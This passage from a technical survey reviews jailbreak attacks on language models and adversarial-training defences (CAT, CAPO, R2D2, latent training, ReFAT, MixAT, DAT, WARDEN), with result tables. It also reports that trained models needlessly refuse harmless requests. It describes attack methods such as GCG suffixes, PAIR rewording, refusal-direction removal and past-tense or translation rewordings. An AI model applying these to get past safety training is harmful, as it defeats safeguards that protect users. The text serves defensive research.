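| Pythia 2.8B | 2,560 | 105 |

Fort explains this by counting dimensions. Across the Pythia models, an attacker had to adjust about 15 to 24 of a vector's numbers to force one output token, even though the largest model has 40 times as many parameters as the smallest. Real tokens give an attacker far less control, because a token is one choice out of about 50,000, while a vector is hundreds or thousands of adjustable numbers. When Fort replaced input tokens in the 70M model, he needed about eight of them to force a single output token. One freely adjustable vector could therefore force as many output tokens as about 200 replaced input tokens.

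If Llama-2-7B, with its 4,096 numbers per vector, followed the same rule as Pythia, one freely chosen vector could force between 170 and 280 tokens. This extrapolates to a larger model, and Phi-1, which Fort also tested, needed about twice as many numbers per token as Pythia. Even so, the embedding attacks of 2024 used up to 20 vectors to force a short opening sentence. That gave them far more control than they needed, so they should have been able to force the sentence whatever training the model had received. The same method could presumably make a model apologise and refuse a harmless request, such as one for a cake recipe.

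A forced opening is very weak evidence about safety training, because the search optimised the input to produce it. What the model writes next is better evidence, because the search did not optimise for it. If the model continues with specific and correct instructions, it had the knowledge, and its training did not make it stop. If it goes back to refusing, its training still affects what it writes after the opening. Giving the search too much freedom can make the continuation less accurate. In Schwinn and colleagues' unlearning results, raising the number of added vectors from one to 20 lowered the share of correct answers from 30.9% to 25.5%. They suspect that the larger attacks fitted the target opening too closely.

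The attack also has some influence on the continuation, because the added vectors stay in the input while the model writes. In Fort's tests on the 70M model, a controlled vector was just as effective with up to 100 other tokens between it and the target text. With 2,000 tokens in between, it could still control about eight output tokens.

Writing the opening into the reply as ordinary text avoids this problem, because no optimised input remains to influence what follows. Qi and colleagues' retrained Llama 2 shows why the two tests should be run together. It gave harmful answers to less than 5% of requests when the researchers supplied the opening, but to 18.4% under GCG, which also aims for a compliant opening. If shallow training fully explained the attacks' success, the rate under GCG should have fallen about as far. The gap suggests that the suffix still affected the model after the first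 few words, a robustness problem that deeper refusal training had not solved.

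## Adversarial training with perturbed embeddings

Developers can also use embedding attacks to strengthen a model's refusals. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model at every training step and teaches it to respond correctly anyway. Mądry and colleagues applied this method to image classifiers.

### A game between attack and training

Adversarial training has the form of a game. An inner search changes the input to do as much damage as possible, and an outer step changes the weights to limit that damage:

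min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here θ stands for the weights, x for an input, y for the right response and δ for the perturbation, whose length may not exceed the radius ε. The search inside the brackets comes first, and looks for the δ with the highest loss while the weights are fixed. The outer step then holds that δ fixed and changes the weights to lower the loss. The new weights have different weak points, so the next update needs a new search. The search usually uses PGD, which may miss the worst perturbation, so a model that has learned to resist PGD can still fail against a better attack.

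To train refusals this way, researchers must choose what the attack is allowed to change. *HarmBench* (2024), which also introduced the requests and classifier of that name, proposed R2D2, a method that trains on text attacks. R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 prompts with GCG suffixes and improves some of them with a few more rounds of GCG before each model update. GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time against the resulting model, a version of the open chat model Zephyr 7B, compared with 31.8% against Llama-2-7B-Chat.

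Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, replaced the suffixes with small changes to the embeddings of the request's own tokens. They call their method continuous adversarial training (CAT). Each harmful training example has a request x, a refusal y and a harmful reply ŷ. The inner search looks for the δ that makes ŷ most likely, and the outer step lowers

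−log π(y | x + δ) + log π(ŷ | x + δ) − log π(v | u)

where π is the model in training. The first term falls as the refusal becomes more likely under attack, and the second falls as the harmful reply becomes less likely. The third term uses an ordinary request u with a helpful reply v and no perturbation. It preserves the model's usefulness, because a model could satisfy the first two terms by refusing everything.

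### One update, from prompt to changed weights

An update of CAT uses a batch of 64 examples, about one in eight of them a harmful request and the rest ordinary conversations. For each harmful request, the model looks up the embeddings of the tokens. The search adds a perturbation to every embedding and adjusts it ten times:

δ_new = Π( δ + α · sign(∇ log π(ŷ | x + δ)) )

The allowed set is a ball of radius ε around each token's embedding, so Π shortens any perturbation longer than ε to length ε and keeps its direction. If embeddings had two dimensions and ε were 0.05, a perturbation of (0.04, 0.04) would have a length of about 0.057, and Π would shorten it to about (0.035, 0.035).

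Unlike Schwinn and colleagues' embedding attack, CAT adds no vectors and limits its perturbations to a small fraction of the average length of the model's token embeddings. Fort's results suggest that training could not succeed without such a limit. Xhonneux and colleagues confirmed that an unlimited attack still drove the loss on the harmful opening to zero on all their trained models.

Suppose that after the search the refusal has a probability of 0.2 and the harmful reply 0.4. The first two terms of the loss are then 1.61 and −0.92, which sum to 0.69. If the update changes the probabilities to 0.25 and 0.35, the sum falls to 0.34. For each original weight matrix W, the update changes only two thin matrices, A and B. W stays fixed, and the model computes with W + AB. This technique, known as LoRA, saves memory. The perturbation is then discarded, and the next update starts a new search.

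The second term has no lower limit, so cutting the probability of an already unlikely harmful reply from 0.01 to 0.0001 still lowers the loss by 4.6. In early experiments this term tended to dominate, and the models stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore set cut-offs below which further decreases in the first two terms hardly count. R2D2 avoids the problem with −log(1 − π(ŷ | x + δ)), which cannot fall below zero, but Xhonneux and colleagues could not find any model that was both robust and useful when they used that term.

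Every refusal in the training data is the same short apology. Labunets's results on stock phrasing suggest that more varied refusals might be harder to remove, though he did not study adversarial training.

### A preference loss in place of usefulness data

The third term of CAT's loss requires a second dataset, which can change how the model behaves on unrelated tasks. Xhonneux and colleagues' other method, CAPO, does without it. It applies the same attack but trains with a relative of DPO called identity preference optimisation:

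( h − 1/(2β) )², where h = log( π(y|x+δ) / π₀(y|x) ) − log( π(ŷ|x+δ) / π₀(ŷ|x) )

As in DPO, π₀ is a frozen reference model, here the model before adversarial training. On a log scale, h measures how much the odds of the refusal over the harmful reply have risen. If β is 0.25, the target for h is 2, so the loss is lowest when the odds under attack are e², or about 7.4, times the reference model's odds without an attack. Unlike DPO's loss, which keeps falling as h grows, this loss rises once h passes the target, so training does not keep pushing the model to become more certain to refuse.

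The reference model always receives the unperturbed request. When the researchers perturbed its input as well, in experiments with DPO, training became unstable.

### The saving in computation

GCG needs many runs of the model to improve a single prompt, and this makes R2D2 expensive. Xhonneux and colleagues counted forward passes, which compute a model's output, and backward passes, which compute gradients:

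| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes per attack | 2,570 | 20 | 20 |
| Updates | 2,000 | 780 | 360 |
| Passes in the whole training | 165,632,000 | 234,000 | 552,960 |
| Seconds per update on one GPU | 1,567.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The headline figure is that CAPO needs 299 times fewer passes than R2D2. CAT needs about 708 times fewer. CAPO makes fewer updates than CAT but needs more passes, because all its training examples are harmful requests and each needs an attack.

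The saving in practice is much smaller. At 1,567.8 seconds per update, R2D2's 2,000 updates would occupy one GPU for 36 days. According to *MixAT* (2025), which compares several kinds of adversarial training, R2D2's developers reported 16 hours on eight GPUs, or a little over five GPU-days. CAT took 6 hours and 40 minutes on two GPUs of the same type, a tenfold saving that cuts the cost from about $192 to $20. Part of the gap between R2D2's estimated and reported times arises because Xhonneux and colleagues assumed that it improves 32 prompts before each update. *HarmBench* gives the number as eight, which would cut R2D2's estimated total to about a quarter.

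CAPO may also work with fewer attack steps per update. On Gemma 2B, training with one step reduced GCG's success rate by 62.5 percentage points, compared with 52.5 for the usual ten. The difference is four requests, which is too few to show that one step is better.

### Results against text attacks

To see whether the protection extends to text, Xhonneux and colleagues tested their models with four text attacks on 40 HarmBench requests. Besides GCG, they used AutoDAN, which evolves prompts by mutation and recombination, and PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewording the request in response to the target's replies. The fourth attack places 64 examples of compliance before the request. The last column of the table gives the share of harmless requests that each model answered:

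| Model | Adversarial training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Examples in prompt | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | None | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 85% | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 0% | 65% |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17.5% | 90% |
| Gemma 2B | None | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 42% | 100% |
| Gemma 2B | CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemma 2B | CAPO | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% | 0% | 100% |
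| Mistral 7B | None | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 0% | 100% |
| Zephyr 7B | None | 75% | 60% | 87.5% | 97.5% | 100% |
| Zephyr 7B | CAT | 5% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 99% |
| Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 42.5% | 42.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | None | 42.5% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 97.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | CAT | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 95% |

(The paper is inconsistent in two places. Its table labels the Zephyr model as trained with CAPO, but its text and list of settings show that it was CAT. The text also gives R2D2's rate under PAIR as 40% instead of 60%.)

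CAT greatly reduced GCG's success on all five models, so resistance to perturbed embeddings carried over to text. CAT was less effective against PAIR, which succeeded as often as before on Phi-3-Mini and still worked on more than three quarters of requests to Mistral.

The paper's introduction and conclusion highlight robustness of "up to 100%". That figure is for one model, the CAPO version of Phi-3-Mini, against GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR. The same model complied with seven of the 40 requests when the prompt contained examples of compliance. Even zero successes in 40 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%, and the researchers lacked the resources to repeat the training and see how much the results vary. They also tried the published "simple adaptive" attack, whose success rate on Phi-3-Mini fell from 100% to 0% after either kind of training. But they ran it with its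 developers' own commands and did not adapt it to CAT.

The gains seem to come from the perturbations themselves. When the researchers trained Gemma and Phi-3-Mini with CAPO's loss but no attack, GCG succeeded on one fewer request than before on Gemma and one more on Phi-3-Mini. A second preference loss did no better.

Later work builds on CAT. *MixAT* starts the inner search from reworded requests. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) treats training signals unequally, and *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) adds a penalty derived from a simplified model.

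### Refusals that depend on wording

Harmful requests in the training data are mostly commands that begin with phrases such as "Tell me" or "Give instructions". A model can lower its training loss by refusing such commands, whatever they ask for. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the R2D2 model refused to tell a story when they asked with a command, but agreed when they began the request with "Could you please".

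They measured this with 40 harmless commands (last column of the table above). The R2D2 model answered fewer than half of them. CAT did much better on most models, though on Phi-3-Mini it left a third of the commands unanswered. The researchers also rewrote harmful requests politely. The polite versions succeeded in 52.5% of attempts against the original Zephyr, 12.5% against its R2D2 version and none against its CAT version. On Gemma, CAPO raised the success rate from 5% to 10%. The classifier missed several harmful replies in this test, so the true rates are probably somewhat higher.

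Standard tests of ability can miss such refusals. Researchers usually give models MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, without the chat template, which marks a message as coming from a user. Without the template, a model does not behave as a chatbot and rarely refuses. Xhonneux and colleagues put 5,700 MMLU questions to the models in chat format. The original models refused none, the R2D2 model refused 308 and the CAT version of Zephyr refused 217. So CAT did not fully prevent needless refusals on Zephyr, even though that model answered nearly all the harmless commands. *MixAT* reports a larger effect with 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous. The original Zephyr complied with 98.8% of them, the published CAT version with 50.8% and the R2D2 version with 33.6%.

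Adversarial training also made the models somewhat less capable in conversation. On MT-Bench, which grades replies out of ten, Zephyr's score fell from 7.28 to 5.51 after CAT and Mistral's from 6.74 to 5.81. MMLU scores, measured without the chat format, fell by less than four percentage points for every model.

### Perturbing the inner layers

Latent adversarial training applies the perturbation to activations inside the model. If f is the part of the model before the chosen layer and g is the rest, the objective becomes

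min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L( g(f(x) + δ), y ) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, give two reasons for perturbing the activations of inner layers. These layers represent the content of a text more abstractly, so a small change there may trigger a failure that is hard to find by searching through inputs. Perturbed activations also include states that no real input would produce, so the training covers more than an attacker could cause through inputs. The researchers want to protect against failures that developers have not anticipated, and do not assume that an attacker can alter the activations.

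Their results for language models were mixed. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on good and bad replies and planted eight trojans, keywords that make the model output a fixed nonsense string. They then tried to remove the bad behaviour by training on good replies alone while perturbing either the embeddings or an early inner layer. The attack was untargeted, so it only made the good reply less likely. On one dataset, perturbing the inner layer suppressed harmful text better than perturbing embeddings but removed the trojans less well. On the other, it removed the trojans better, and the two methods did not clearly differ on undesirable text. Some configurations of both methods even strengthened the trojans. The researchers did not test jailbreaks.

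Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, made the attack targeted, so that it steers the model towards a specific harmful reply, as CAT's does. PGD perturbs the activations at four layers spread through the model, each with its own radius, and only at the positions of the prompt. The losses resemble R2D2's, with an extra term that keeps the model's predictions on harmless conversations close to the original ones. For jailbreaks, the researchers combined these latent attacks with embedding attacks. On Llama 3 8B, with StrongReject as the judge, the attacks succeeded at these rates:

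| Attack | Original model | Refusal training without attacks | Refusal training with embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Opening of the reply supplied | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples in the prompt, plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

Refusal training without attacks produced most of the improvement against GCG, whereas Xhonneux and colleagues' control did not improve. The two kinds of training used different data and losses, and either could explain why the results differed. Perturbations were clearly necessary against PAIR, which succeeded more often after plain refusal training than before it. It is unclear from the table whether the embedding attacks or the latent attacks contributed more. An untargeted version of the combined training did much worse when the attacker used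 GCG or supplied the opening of the reply.

The judge probably overcounted successful attacks. After reading replies, Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the successes it counted were false positives. But they also manually found prompts that still worked on the trained model. The adversarial training lowered the model's MMLU score from 63.8% to 61.3%.

On Llama 2, the combined training needed over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU-hours. As with CAT, counting passes overstates the reduction in GPU time because it doesn't account for how many passes a GPU can run in parallel.

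### Training with the refusal direction removed

If successful attacks mostly work by suppressing the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found, a developer can skip the search for attacks and suppress that direction during training. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) call this method ReFAT in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*. Like Arditi and colleagues, they compute a direction for each layer by subtracting the model's average activations on harmless requests from its average activations on harmful ones. In a share of the training examples with harmful requests, ReFAT removes this direction from the model's activations and trains the model to refuse anyway. Training changes the direction, so ReFAT recomputes it every four updates from 32 requests of each kind. The model also trains on harmless requests with the direction left in place, and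 ReFAT removes nothing after training ends.

Yu and colleagues checked the premise on three models and four kinds of attack, including GCG and PAIR. Successful attacks moved the activations against the refusal direction much more than chance would predict. When the researchers reset the activations along that direction to their usual value for harmful requests, the attacks almost stopped working. This evidence is much broader than Arditi and colleagues', which came from a single suffix.

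They also argue that removing the refusal direction approximates the worst possible perturbation. To test this, they compared the refusal direction with 99 random directions and found that it was among the most damaging when taken from the last few layers. A perturbation found by PGD would have been a harder comparison, since a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions has little effect on any particular behaviour.

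They tested the trained models on 400 requests and averaged the success rates over three judges. "Direction removed" means that the attacker deletes the refusal direction from the activations, which requires the weights:

| Training | Llama 3 8B: GCG | PAIR | Direction removed | Mistral 7B: GCG | PAIR | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% | 63.5% | 69.7% | 85.6% |
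| Refusal training without attacks | 28.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% | 57.5% | 43.4% | 70.0% |
| R2D2 | 22.5% | 19.4% | 43.9% | 22.7% | 39.5% | 44.6% |
| CAT | 11.8% | 16.1% | 36.5% | 19.9% | 45.7% | 67.2% |
| Latent adversarial training | 9.1% | 20.7% | 45.0% | – | – | – |
| ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% | 16.6% | 21.8% | 21.1% |

ReFAT defended about as well as CAT against GCG and better against PAIR, particularly on Mistral, where CAT again left the model exposed to rewording. ReFAT needed an average of 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass per training step, compared with 11 of each for CAT. The comparison with latent adversarial training is less fair, because Yu and colleagues tested a model that Sheshadri's group had already released instead of training their own on the same data.

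ReFAT's lead in the "direction removed" columns is unsurprising, since the model trained against that attack. Under the attack, the ReFAT version of Llama 3 sometimes began with a friendly phrase that sounded like compliance and then refused, so its refusal no longer depended entirely on the first few words. An attacker with the weights could still look for other directions, because Yu and colleagues removed only one, and Wollschläger and colleagues later found several that control refusal separately.

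Some GCG prompts still worked, too. They often made the model reply in another language, such as Italian, or in heavy slang. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the harmless instructions they used to compute the refusal direction, which contained little slang or text in other languages, and suggest using a more varied set.

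## Why robustness to embedding attacks carries over to text, and where it stops

CAT trains a model on perturbed embeddings that don't correspond to any text. Each perturbed vector stays close to the embedding of a real token, usually too close to reach any other token's, and the training never adds a suffix to a request. The trained models still resist GCG, which only adds suffixes made of real tokens, but they often fail against PAIR, which uses prompts in ordinary English.

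### A proof for a simplified model

In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang study the first result using a model that is much simpler than a language model but also learns a task from its prompt. The prompt holds N worked examples, each a list of numbers xᵢ with an answer yᵢ = w · xᵢ, and ends with a new list x_q whose answer is missing. The weights w change from prompt to prompt, so the model has to work them out from the examples. For example, with one number per list, the examples (1, 3) and (2, 6) give w = 3, so the answer for a new number 4 is 12.

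The model first multiplies every list of numbers in its input by an embedding matrix W, just as a language model multiplies one-hot vectors by its embedding matrix. A single layer of linear attention, a simplified form of the attention in language models, then makes the prediction. During training, an attacker moves the embedding of each example by up to ε in whatever direction makes the prediction worst. In the test, the attacker instead changes each of the last M examples by up to ρ before the model multiplies them by W, which stands in for adding a GCG suffix. The training attack therefore acts on embeddings and the test attack on the input, as with CAT and GCG.

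The exact training loss is too complicated to minimise by hand, so Fu and Wang minimise a simpler quantity that is never smaller than it. They then prove that the resulting model's average error under the test attack is at most

C₁ · (1 + Mρ²/N²) · (σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + C₂

Here σ₁ to σ_d are the singular values of W, which measure how strongly W stretches its input in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. C₁ and C₂ don't depend on ε. A larger training radius makes the first term smaller, and Fu and Wang attribute CAT's success against text attacks to this.

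Their formula for the trained model's prediction is more revealing than the bound. If each x is a single number with an average square of 1 and there are many examples, the formula reduces to

prediction ≈ ŵ · x_q · s² / (s² + ε²)

where ŵ is the estimate of w from the examples and s is the only entry of W. Adversarial training multiplies every prediction by a factor below one. The attack works by distorting ŵ, so the same factor shrinks its effect. If s is 1, a radius of 1 halves all predictions and a radius of 3 divides them by ten. With W fixed, a very large radius drives every prediction to zero. No suffix can change that prediction, but the model has stopped using the examples altogether.

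Shrinking the predictions helps only against strong attacks. Suppose the right answer is 10 and the attacker can move the unshrunk prediction up or down by a certain amount:

| Factor | Worst error, attack of up to 30 | Worst error, attack of up to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no adversarial training) | 30 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 8 |
| 0 (always predicts zero) | 10 | 10 |

Against the weaker attack, adversarial training increases the worst-case error. The bound falls as ε grows in both cases because the proof drops the term that lowers the error when predictions agree with the right answers. The bound also never falls below C₂, which is twice the error of always predicting zero, so it cannot show that the trained model is better than one that ignores its input. Training also adjusts W, and doubling the embeddings whenever ε doubled would cancel the effect of the larger radius.

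The simplified model also lacks refusals. Any wrong number counts as a successful attack, whereas a jailbreak has to produce a particular kind of reply. The simplified training has no equivalent of the separate part of CAT's loss that preserves helpful answers to ordinary requests. The test attack can move examples only a limited distance, while GCG can choose any tokens. The proof makes it plausible that training on embeddings protects against changes to the input, but it does not show how a language model acquires that protection.

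### Tests on six language models

Fu and Wang also used the bound to design a variant of CAT. The first term is small when the singular values of W are neither very large nor very small. If the radius is 1 and the singular values are 3 and 1, the fraction in the bound is 82/2, or 41. If they are 2.5 and 1.5, it is about 7.3. The variant, ER-CAT, adds a penalty to CAT's loss:

β · [ (σ₁ − σ̄)² + … + (σ_d − σ̄)² ]

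where σ̄ is the average singular value and β sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, the penalty would fall from 2β to 0.5β.

The experiments covered six open models, trained with both methods and attacked on 100 harmful requests. The success rates below are averages over five replies to each attack prompt. To measure usefulness, a judge model compared the tested model's replies to ordinary requests with those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The win rate is how often the judge preferred the tested model, with a correction for length.

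| Model | GCG: original | GCG: CAT | GCG: ER-CAT | Win rate: original | Win rate: CAT | Win rate: ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6% | 12.6% | 16.4% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6% | 7.4% | 7.6% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0% | 23.6% | 15.6% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2% | 20.6% | 16.8% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
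| Gemma 2B | 41.8% | 18.0% | 16.0% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

CAT reduced GCG's success on every model, but every model also became less useful. The two largest reductions, on Vicuna and Mistral, came with drops of 40 and 75 points in the win rate. A model that rarely answers anything well will also rarely answer a harmful request well, so some of this robustness may be lost ability. When Fu and Wang raised the training radius on Vicuna, the win rate after CAT fell quickly, as expected from the formula for the simplified model.

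Averaging over five replies also makes the defence look stronger than the usual count does. If one harmful reply out of five counts as a success, GCG's success rate on the CAT version of Vicuna is 31%.

ER-CAT clearly improved on CAT only for Llama 2, where it lowered the success of all six attacks and reduced usefulness by less than two points. On Vicuna, it left the model far more useful than CAT did but defended worse against all six attacks, and PAIR's success rose from 7.8% to 16.0%. On Llama 3.1, it left the model much less useful than CAT did and defended only slightly better against GCG.

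The penalty may not be responsible for these differences. Fu and Wang gave the adversarial part of the loss a weight of 0.5 in CAT and 0.1 in ER-CAT. A lower weight alone should make a model more useful and less robust, which is what happened on Vicuna. They don't report CAT with the lower weight and no penalty, which would show whether the penalty is responsible. They did vary β from 0.2 to 1 and were surprised that it made little difference, possibly because the optimiser rescales the gradients.

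### Requests outside the ball

The proof concerns attacks that leave the task in place and tamper with part of the input. GCG works the same way, since it keeps the harmful request in the prompt word for word, but PAIR changes the request itself. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) explains why this is a problem for CAT. CAT minimises the average worst-case loss over a fixed set of known requests, while a developer wants to minimise it over all the harmful prompts people might write. The two averages can differ because PGD misses the worst perturbations, or because the known requests are a poor sample. Work on adversarial training has concentrated on the first problem. Because of the second, a model may refuse a request and then comply when someone puts it in the past tense or translates it into a less common language. Such a rewording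 has different tokens, often in a different order and number. CAT's perturbations only adjust the vectors at existing positions, so a small ball around the original request does not contain the rewording.

Hu and colleagues describe prompts such as GCG's as model-specific because they exploit peculiarities of one model. Natural rewordings are data-specific because they resemble text that many models learned from, so they should work on many models. To check this, the researchers tested prompts that had succeeded against Llama 3 8B on five other models, two of which had been trained to resist attacks. The natural prompts transferred far better than GCG's.

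### Starting the search from a rewording

MixAT, a training method from 2025, deals with rewordings by moving the ball. It replaces a request x with a persuasive rewording x′ and then runs CAT's embedding attack from there. The training inputs have the form

x′ + δ, where x′ is a rewording of x and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The rewordings use 40 persuasion strategies. About half the training batches start from the original request, because a model trained only on elaborate rewordings can become worse at refusing plain requests.

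In *MixAT*, Dékány, Balauca and colleagues compared this with simpler combinations. The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B on 40 harmful requests. A request counts in the fifth column if any of seven attacks succeeded, one of which was simply to make the request. The last column shows compliance with XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous:

| Training | Persuasive rewordings | PAIR | GCG | At least one attack | XSTest compliance |
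|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 45.0% | 67.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| CAT | 30.0% | 70.0% | 7.5% | 82.5% | 48.4% |
| Rewordings only | 2.5% | 22.5% | 52.5% | 70.0% | 84.4% |
| CAT and rewordings, separately | 10.0% | 25.0% | 20.0% | 37.5% | 32.8% |
| MixAT | 0% | 2.5% | 22.5% | 25.0% | 40.0% |
| MixAT with some GCG prompts | 0% | 7.5% | 2.5% | 15.0% | 47.6% |

CAT protected against GCG but not PAIR, and training on rewordings did the reverse. After CAT, at least one attack still succeeded on nearly every request, even though GCG almost never did.

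MixAT, which perturbs the rewordings, worked better than training on rewordings and perturbed requests separately. The difference on Llama 3 was only five requests. But Dékány and colleagues also tried nine proportions of rewordings on Zephyr, and MixAT had the lower overall failure rate in eight of them. They suggest that MixAT covers more of the space of possible attacks. In their measurements, a perturbed rewording was less similar to the original request, and closer to GCG's prompts, than a plain rewording or a perturbed request was.

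The attacks also have to be recomputed as the model changes during training. When the researchers computed the training attacks in advance on the original model, the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded rose from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3 and from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr. The protection apparently depends on training against attacks on the weaknesses the model still has, not merely on exposing it to unusual vectors.

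MixAT took less time to train than CAT because it needed fewer updates. Adding GCG prompts to a tenth of MixAT's training made it take about eight times as much compute.

These figures are rough. Three rounds of the same attacks on the same CAT version of Zephyr succeeded on 70%, 40% and 55% of the requests, and PAIR's own success rate ranged from 5% to 42.5%. MixAT's results were steadier, between 12.5% and 17.5%. The main experiments also used models with weights compressed to four bits. Without compression in training and testing, the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded rose from 67.5% to 90% for the CAT version of Zephyr and from 15% to 22.5% for MixAT.

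### Generating the missing prompts

MixAT depends on a fixed list of persuasion strategies. To get a broader sample of natural prompts, Hu and colleagues used a diffusion language model. An ordinary language model predicts a reply from a prompt, but a diffusion model can fill in gaps anywhere in a text, so it can also start from a reply and propose prompts that the reply would naturally answer.

The researchers generated 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour in the training data, kept the 16 that were most effective against the model they wanted to protect, and ran CAT on these prompts. They call this method distributional adversarial training (DAT). For both DAT and their CAT models, they restricted the number of attack steps but set no practical limit on the size of the perturbations.

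For Llama 3 8B, they tested 100 harmful behaviours. "Random edits" means 1,000 copies of a request with scrambled words, changed capitals and altered characters, and "generated prompts" come from a diffusion model:

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Random edits | Generated prompts | At least one attack | XSTest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 0.660 |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 0.464 |
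| Latent adversarial training | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 0.444 |
| MixAT with some GCG prompts | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 0.456 |
| Generated prompts, no embedding attack | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 0.536 |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 0.464 |

(The fifth attack, which samples 1,000 replies to the plain request, succeeded on at most 4% of behaviours after any of this training.)

The version trained without embedding attacks resisted generated prompts better than DAT, but random edits defeated it on 88% of behaviours. MixAT's comparison showed the same pattern with different prompts and attacks. Training on natural prompts teaches a model to recognise more kinds of harmful request, while training on embedding attacks teaches it to keep refusing when someone tampers with the wording, so neither can replace the other.

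DAT's large lead in the "at least one" column comes entirely from the generated prompts. Without that attack, CAT would have failed on at most 17% of behaviours and MixAT on at most 10%, while DAT would have failed on at least 8%. DAT also trained on prompts from the same kind of generator, although for different harmful behaviours. An attack using natural prompts from another source would be a fairer test. The generated prompts still exposed a real weakness in CAT, since anyone could type them.

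Hu and colleagues support the method with a theorem. If the loss always lies between −M and M, the average worst-case losses on the generated and true prompts differ by at most 2Mη, where η is the total variation distance between the two prompt distributions (0 if they are identical, 1 if they have nothing in common). Any two averages between −M and M differ by at most 2M, so the theorem is informative only if η is small, and the researchers did not measure η.

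The theorem also assumes that training uses the generator's prompts without selection, whereas DAT keeps the most effective 16 out of 1,000. At equal levels of compliance with harmless requests, a model trained on the 16 best prompts resisted generated prompts on 78% of behaviours, compared with 39% for a model trained on the 16 worst. Increasing the number of good prompts per behaviour from one to 16 reduced the attack's success from 54% to 22%. The experiments favour training on many effective natural prompts, but they provide less evidence on whether those prompts must match the true distribution.

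### Giving the hardest examples more weight

A developer can also keep the same attacks and change how the training uses them. CAT averages the losses of its attacked examples, so a few severe failures can disappear among many easy successes. WARDEN, the method that Zhang, Birrell and colleagues introduced in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, replaces the average with

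T · log( (e^(L₁/T) + … + e^(L_n/T)) / n )

where L₁ to L_n are the losses and T controls how much the hardest examples dominate. Each example's influence on the update is proportional to e^(L/T). For losses of 1, 1 and 3, ordinary averaging gives each example a third of the influence. With T = 10 the hardest example gets 38%, and with T = 1 it gets 79%.

This formula comes from another game, in which an imaginary opponent redistributes weight among the examples to make the average loss as high as possible, but must keep the weights close to equal, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. WARDEN either learns T along with the model or recomputes it for every batch. On Mistral 7B, recomputing it gave an average attack success rate of 20.6%, compared with 36.9% for a learned T and 53.6% for a fixed one. Letting the opponent move the weights too far from equal made the model less robust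 again, probably because a handful of examples then dominated the training.

Zhang and colleagues added WARDEN to CAT, to MixAT and to CAPO, the version of continuous adversarial training with a preference loss. The next table shows some of their results on 40 harmful requests, averaged over four attacks, together with the share of 40 harmless commands that the models answered:

| Model and training | Attack success before | Attack success with WARDEN | Harmless commands answered before | Harmless commands answered with WARDEN |
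|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, CAPO | 44.1% | 20.6% | 97.5% | 95% |
| Zephyr 7B, CAPO | 22.6% | 12.1% | 97.5% | 47.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, CAT (learned T) | 6.3% | 0% | 100% | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B, CAT (recomputed T) | 6.3% | 4.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B, MixAT (learned T) | 3.1% | 1.3% | 90% | 100% |

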